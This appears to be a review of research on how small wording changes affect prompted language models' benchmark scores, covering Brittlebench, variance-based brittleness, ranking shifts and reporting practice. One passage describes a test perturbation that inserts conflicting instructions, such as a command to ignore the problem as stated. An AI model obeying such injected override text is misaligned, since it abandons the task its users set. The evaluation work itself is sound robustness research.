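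Other tests give the judge two answers, one of which is known to be better. These tests should show each pair twice, once in each order, and count it as correct only if the judge chooses the better answer both times. Like consistency on a contrast set, this score separates a judge that always chooses the first answer from one that guesses. The two faults need different remedies, because averaging over both orders can cancel a preference for the first answer but doesn't help a judge that guesses.

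Pairs of this kind still depend on one answer being right and the other wrong. RewardBench 2 (2025), a benchmark for models that score answers, has a section for questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scoring model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, without scoring one colour much higher than another. A scoring model that gave red 0.9, green 0.5 and brown 0.4 would rank the three acceptably, but the gap between the two correct answers would be four times the gap between green and brown. Training another model on those scores would teach it to favour "red" much more strongly than to avoid "brown".

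## How sensitive are prompted language models to small changes of wording?

A model trained for NLI receives only the two sentences, while a prompted language model receives them inside a text that the tester has to write. That text can vary in many ways without changing the task. The instruction might be "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" or "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" A line break or a dash can separate the sentences. The tester can also change which solved examples to include, how many to use and how to order them, and can reorder the answer options. Five instructions, four layouts, three sets of examples and the 24 possible orders of four options give 1,440 prompts for each question, and a benchmark score normally comes from only one of them.

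The wording of the answer options also matters if a benchmark compares the probabilities that the model gives to their texts, because a correct option can lose to a wrong one if its phrasing is unusual. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tries to reduce this effect by scoring each option by its best paraphrase.

### From edited questions to edited prompts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, compares prompted models on many tasks and includes a measure of robustness. HELM edits the questions by adding misspellings and extra spaces and by changing capitals and contractions. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) traces these edits to NL-Augmenter. A model's score on an item is its worst result on any version. HELM therefore measures worst-case accuracy, but only over a short, fixed list of edits, because a real attack would need too many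 queries. It uses these edits only for classification, question answering and information retrieval, since it is hard to say how the reference for a long generated text should change.

Later tools edited the rest of the prompt. PromptBench imitates users' errors by changing characters, words or sentences and measures the drop in performance, according to the review of earlier work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). FormatSpread, a method by Sclar, Choi and colleagues, keeps the words the same but varies separators, capitals and spacing, and reports how widely the scores differ. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites their most extreme result, a difference of 76 points on a single task. As with worst-case accuracy, two such figures are comparable only if the testers tried the same formats.

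*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, using over 6.5 million test instances. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so the paper recommends evaluating models with several prompts. How to combine the results depends on how the model will be used. A developer who can tune one prompt for one model may care most about the best score, while a company whose customers write their own prompts needs to know the average score and have some idea of the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study in which Llama 2 70B scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its best.

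Habba, Arviv and colleagues published DOVE in 2025, a large dataset of models' predictions under varied prompts. As with the saved outputs in GEMv2, other researchers can study the predictions without running the models again. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) list DOVE as covering changes to instructions and other parts of the prompt, but not word-level edits or paraphrases. They set out to cover all these kinds of change together.

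### What Brittlebench changes

Brittlebench edits existing benchmarks automatically. Six of the eight in the study are multiple choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the other two, models write code (HumanEval) or solve school maths problems (GSM8K). The edits fall into four groups:

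| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typing errors, missing stop words, extra spaces, merged or split words |
| Padding | five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Added text | a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | different words, different sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

An edit counts as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it. Tran's judge instead assessed general similarity of meaning. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions after the four edits most likely to do damage: typing errors, missing stop words, merged words and split words. It classified 99.8% as keeping the crucial information. In some of the five failures, an edit damaged a phrase like "greater than" or deleted a small word that linked two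 quantities.

Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and edit, and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, the experts must have found more damage than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 rejected only five questions in all, so nearly all the disagreements would have to be questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. Those questions would make up between 5% and 6% of the experts' sample. If 6% of questions had become unanswerable, a model with 80% accuracy that had to guess among four options on those would lose about three points without being brittle.

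The typing errors are also much denser than most people's. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting one.

### Splitting the variation in two

To calculate brittleness, a tester has to separate the effect of wording on a model's correctness from the effect of difficulty. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the wording. Brittlebench uses the law of total variance to separate the two:

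$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{wording}}$$

Take two questions in four wordings each. The model gets one question right all four times and the other twice.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 6 of 8 answers are right: 0.75 × 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Part from wording | average of 0 (always right) and 0.5 × 0.5 (right half the time) | 0.125 |
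| Part from questions | the shares right, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from their mean: 0.25² | 0.0625 |

Brittleness is the part due to wording divided by the total, here 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds. To get one figure for a model, Romanou and colleagues sum each part across all benchmarks before dividing.

Each version of a question was run once. If a model's answers vary between runs with the same wording, that variation also counts as brittleness, so the part attributed to wording is described as an upper bound. The figure also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher edits would raise it.

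Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and more than 25% in the commercial ones. MMLU and GPQA were the benchmarks with the highest brittleness, at over half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have mastered the content and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU but not for GPQA, which remained hard for open models of this kind. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently each time the wording changes, which also raises brittleness.

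### How far the scores fell

These are unedited scores on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the largest drops within each group of edits, in percentage points, for prompts without solved examples:

| Model | Unedited score | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
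| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by up to about 21%. This figure seems to refer to Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell by 21.6 points, or about half, when the text was put in quotation marks. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The models may cope well with natural rewording, or GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have put the questions in a more standard style that is easier for other models.

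Each figure in the table comes from the most damaging edit in its group. The average drop across all six word-level edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The 95% intervals for their largest drops overlap widely (4.2 to 10.1 for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5), so the study doesn't show which of the two is more robust to word-level edits.

GPT-5's results may not represent the model well. Run with minimal reasoning, it scored lower on the unedited questions than Qwen3 4B, a very small model. It also lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under ten different edits, including an added persona, paraphrases and spaces around punctuation. No other model lost more than 1.1 points from the added spaces. Losses this similar could come from a difference between the runs rather than from the wording. Running the unedited questions again would help settle this. The developers of both models have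 since released newer ones.

Some of the lost points may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. The models had to put their choice inside a tag, and the program read only the tag. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 10.7%, although guessing would give more than 20% on these questions, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form. That is a problem for anyone who processes the answers automatically, but it is different from not understanding the question.

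The code results have a similar problem. Word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the errors into its programs, for instance by writing "numbe r" for "number". Spelling and spacing are part of a program, so these edits probably change the task.

### Changes in the ranking

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where two nearly tied models traded places, which could happen by chance. Rank correlations are more informative because they show how much the order changed. Among six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping all three pairs gives 0.83. For prompts without solved examples, adding spaces around punctuation hardly changed the order, with an average correlation of 0.91. Adding line breaks at each end gave 0.63, a larger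 change than swapping all three pairs. Padding changes the order this much because it affects models unequally. For example, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points but Qwen3 32B's by only 4.6.

### Does robustness come with skill?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue that researchers see so much brittleness because they mostly test hard tasks, and that a model which has mastered a task should answer consistently however the prompt is worded.

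Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each item appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two or four solved examples in the prompt, three noise settings (one with no noise) and two levels of randomness in the model's choice of words. A model counted as robust on an item only if all 24 answers were the same. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, where the models scored 95% to 97%, they were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models will become robust as they master more tasks, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

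The models are compared with a baseline in which every answer has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. At 97% accuracy, the baseline's chance of 24 right answers in a row is 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The models did far better, but so would any model whose errors fell mainly on the same few hard questions. The comparison shows that errors cluster, but it doesn't show that skill makes models robust.

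The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use different measures. For example, two models might each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with each question asked in ten wordings. Model A gets 90 questions right in every wording and misses one wording of each of the other ten. Model B gets 40 right in every wording, 40 wrong in every wording, and 20 right in half of the wordings.

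| | Accuracy | Same answer every time | Variance from wording | Total variance | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 90% | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 91% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20% |

Model A is the more robust of the two models by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' measure, but by far the more brittle by Brittlebench's. It makes so few errors that those caused by wording account for nearly all of its variance. Brittleness is therefore a poor guide to how often changes of wording will affect a user, and a report should also give the variance from wording before it is divided by the total variance.

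Researchers still disagree about whether accuracy is enough to predict robustness. Accuracy seems to predict fairly well which tasks a model will handle consistently, but not which of two models is more robust. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B scored almost the same on unedited inputs, but padding lowered Claude's score by at most 1.9 points and Qwen's by as much as 16.5.

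A model can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables with its own measure of robustness. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% correctly but had the highest robustness of all 14 models, at 63%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues advise trusting models on tasks the models have mastered. That may be reasonable for light edits like the ones they used, but they did not test commercial models or attacks.

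### Turning up the dose

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how heavily the text was edited. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typing errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points with errors in 10% of the words and by 3.4 to 10.6 points with errors in 50%. Brittlebench's default is closer to the 50% setting, so ordinary typing errors probably do much less harm than its word-level figures suggest.

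Typing errors had no clear effect on GPQA scores. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the errors, but several models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. They also describe two small Gemma models as especially robust on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. One of them scored 7.35% on the unedited questions and 20% to 22% on every edited version. Typing errors can hardly have tripled its accuracy, so the unedited run was almost certainly faulty.

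Golsefid grades edits by how much of the text they change. Starting from 100 school maths problems, a language model generated 5,673 edited versions, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of them. The edits belong to seven families with five levels each. A model's collapse point in a family is the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 94.3% on the unedited problems, so its collapse point is the first level at which it scores below 75.4%.

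Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed at any level of paraphrase, typing errors, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of typing errors. All four models eventually collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore the problem as stated. This test differs from the others because it assumes the original answer is still right even though the prompt also asks for something else.

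The overall scores in this study are misleading at level five, the highest level. Accuracy for o4-mini falls from 98% on the unedited problems to 65% at level five, but that level includes questions made unanswerable by an impossible premise, which models should refuse and o4-mini rarely did. Scores for the separate families show that o4-mini remained robust to rewording.

### Altering the answer options

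Kodavali and Singh also edited the answer options. When they replaced a wrong option with "None of these", accuracy on MMLU rose slightly for 10 of the 12 models. When they replaced the right option, so that "None of these" became the correct answer, every model did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.4% with the first edit and fell to 5.4% with the second.

Replacing the right option with "None of these" changes the task, because the model now has to reject every specific answer instead of finding the best one. If the question asks for the most likely explanation, one of the remaining options may also be defensible. But an accuracy of 5.4% is so far below chance that the model must have been avoiding "None of these" almost every time. This would also raise its accuracy on the other version, where "None of these" is wrong, although removing a tempting wrong option makes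 that version easier anyway.

On MuSR, which has questions about short stories and often only two or three options, the bias was instead toward "None of these". Llama 3.2 1B scored 66.7% when that option was right and 13.8% when it was wrong. A tester who used only one benchmark, or only one of the two edits, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the models' biases.

Adding "All of the above" as a wrong option is a cleaner test because the right answer stays among the options. This change lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score on MMLU from 46.0% to 5.9%, while Phi-4's score fell only from 76.9% to 74.7%.

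### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5 from typing errors, missing stop words and extra spaces. These edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy on both the original and the edited questions, but it reduced the drop by only 0.4 points. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

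Reasoning can give a model more accuracy to lose when the wording of a prompt changes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in some of the words lowered it to 70%.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that when models score recorded behaviour against a written instruction, paraphrasing the instruction can change the score. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the paraphrases but made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen3 model more sensitive. Larger models in the same family also tended to be more sensitive. These results may not carry over to other tasks, such as answering exam questions, but they are reason enough to test a reasoning model's robustness instead of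 assuming it.

### What to report

A report on a prompted model should give the model's scores on several wordings of the prompt, chosen before anyone sees the results. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) does this on a small scale by giving the lowest and highest score over four wordings. A report that compares models should also show whether their ranking stays the same across wordings. *AlienBench* (2026) compares its original prompt and five rewordings in pairs, giving both the average change in a model's score and the rank correlation between the models' scores. These figures measure different things, because a new wording can lower every model's score by ten points without changing the ranking.

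Neither the range nor the average shows how many individual answers changed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four wordings and gets a different 20 wrong each time. It scores 80% on every wording, so the range is zero, yet it gets 80 of the questions wrong in one wording and right in the other three. Tran's swaps of commonly confused words had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The report should therefore count the questions that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, and give the share that the model answered correctly in every wording.

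For comparison, the report should include the same counts for two runs of the original wording. It should also include how much reasoning the model was allowed, with unreadable answers counted separately from wrong ones.

An average change near zero needs a confidence interval too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models, for example, whether they would first attend to a painting left in the rain or a dog in a waterproof coat. It reworded 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living subject first. The confidence intervals account for similarities between prompts based on the same situation, and the paper limits its claim to the kind of rewording it tested.

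*POSIX* (2024) noted that the model cards and announcements of the most widely used language models often had no analysis of prompt sensitivity. A modest analysis needs only 3,000 answers, which is enough to ask 500 questions in five wordings, including the original, and to run the original a second time.
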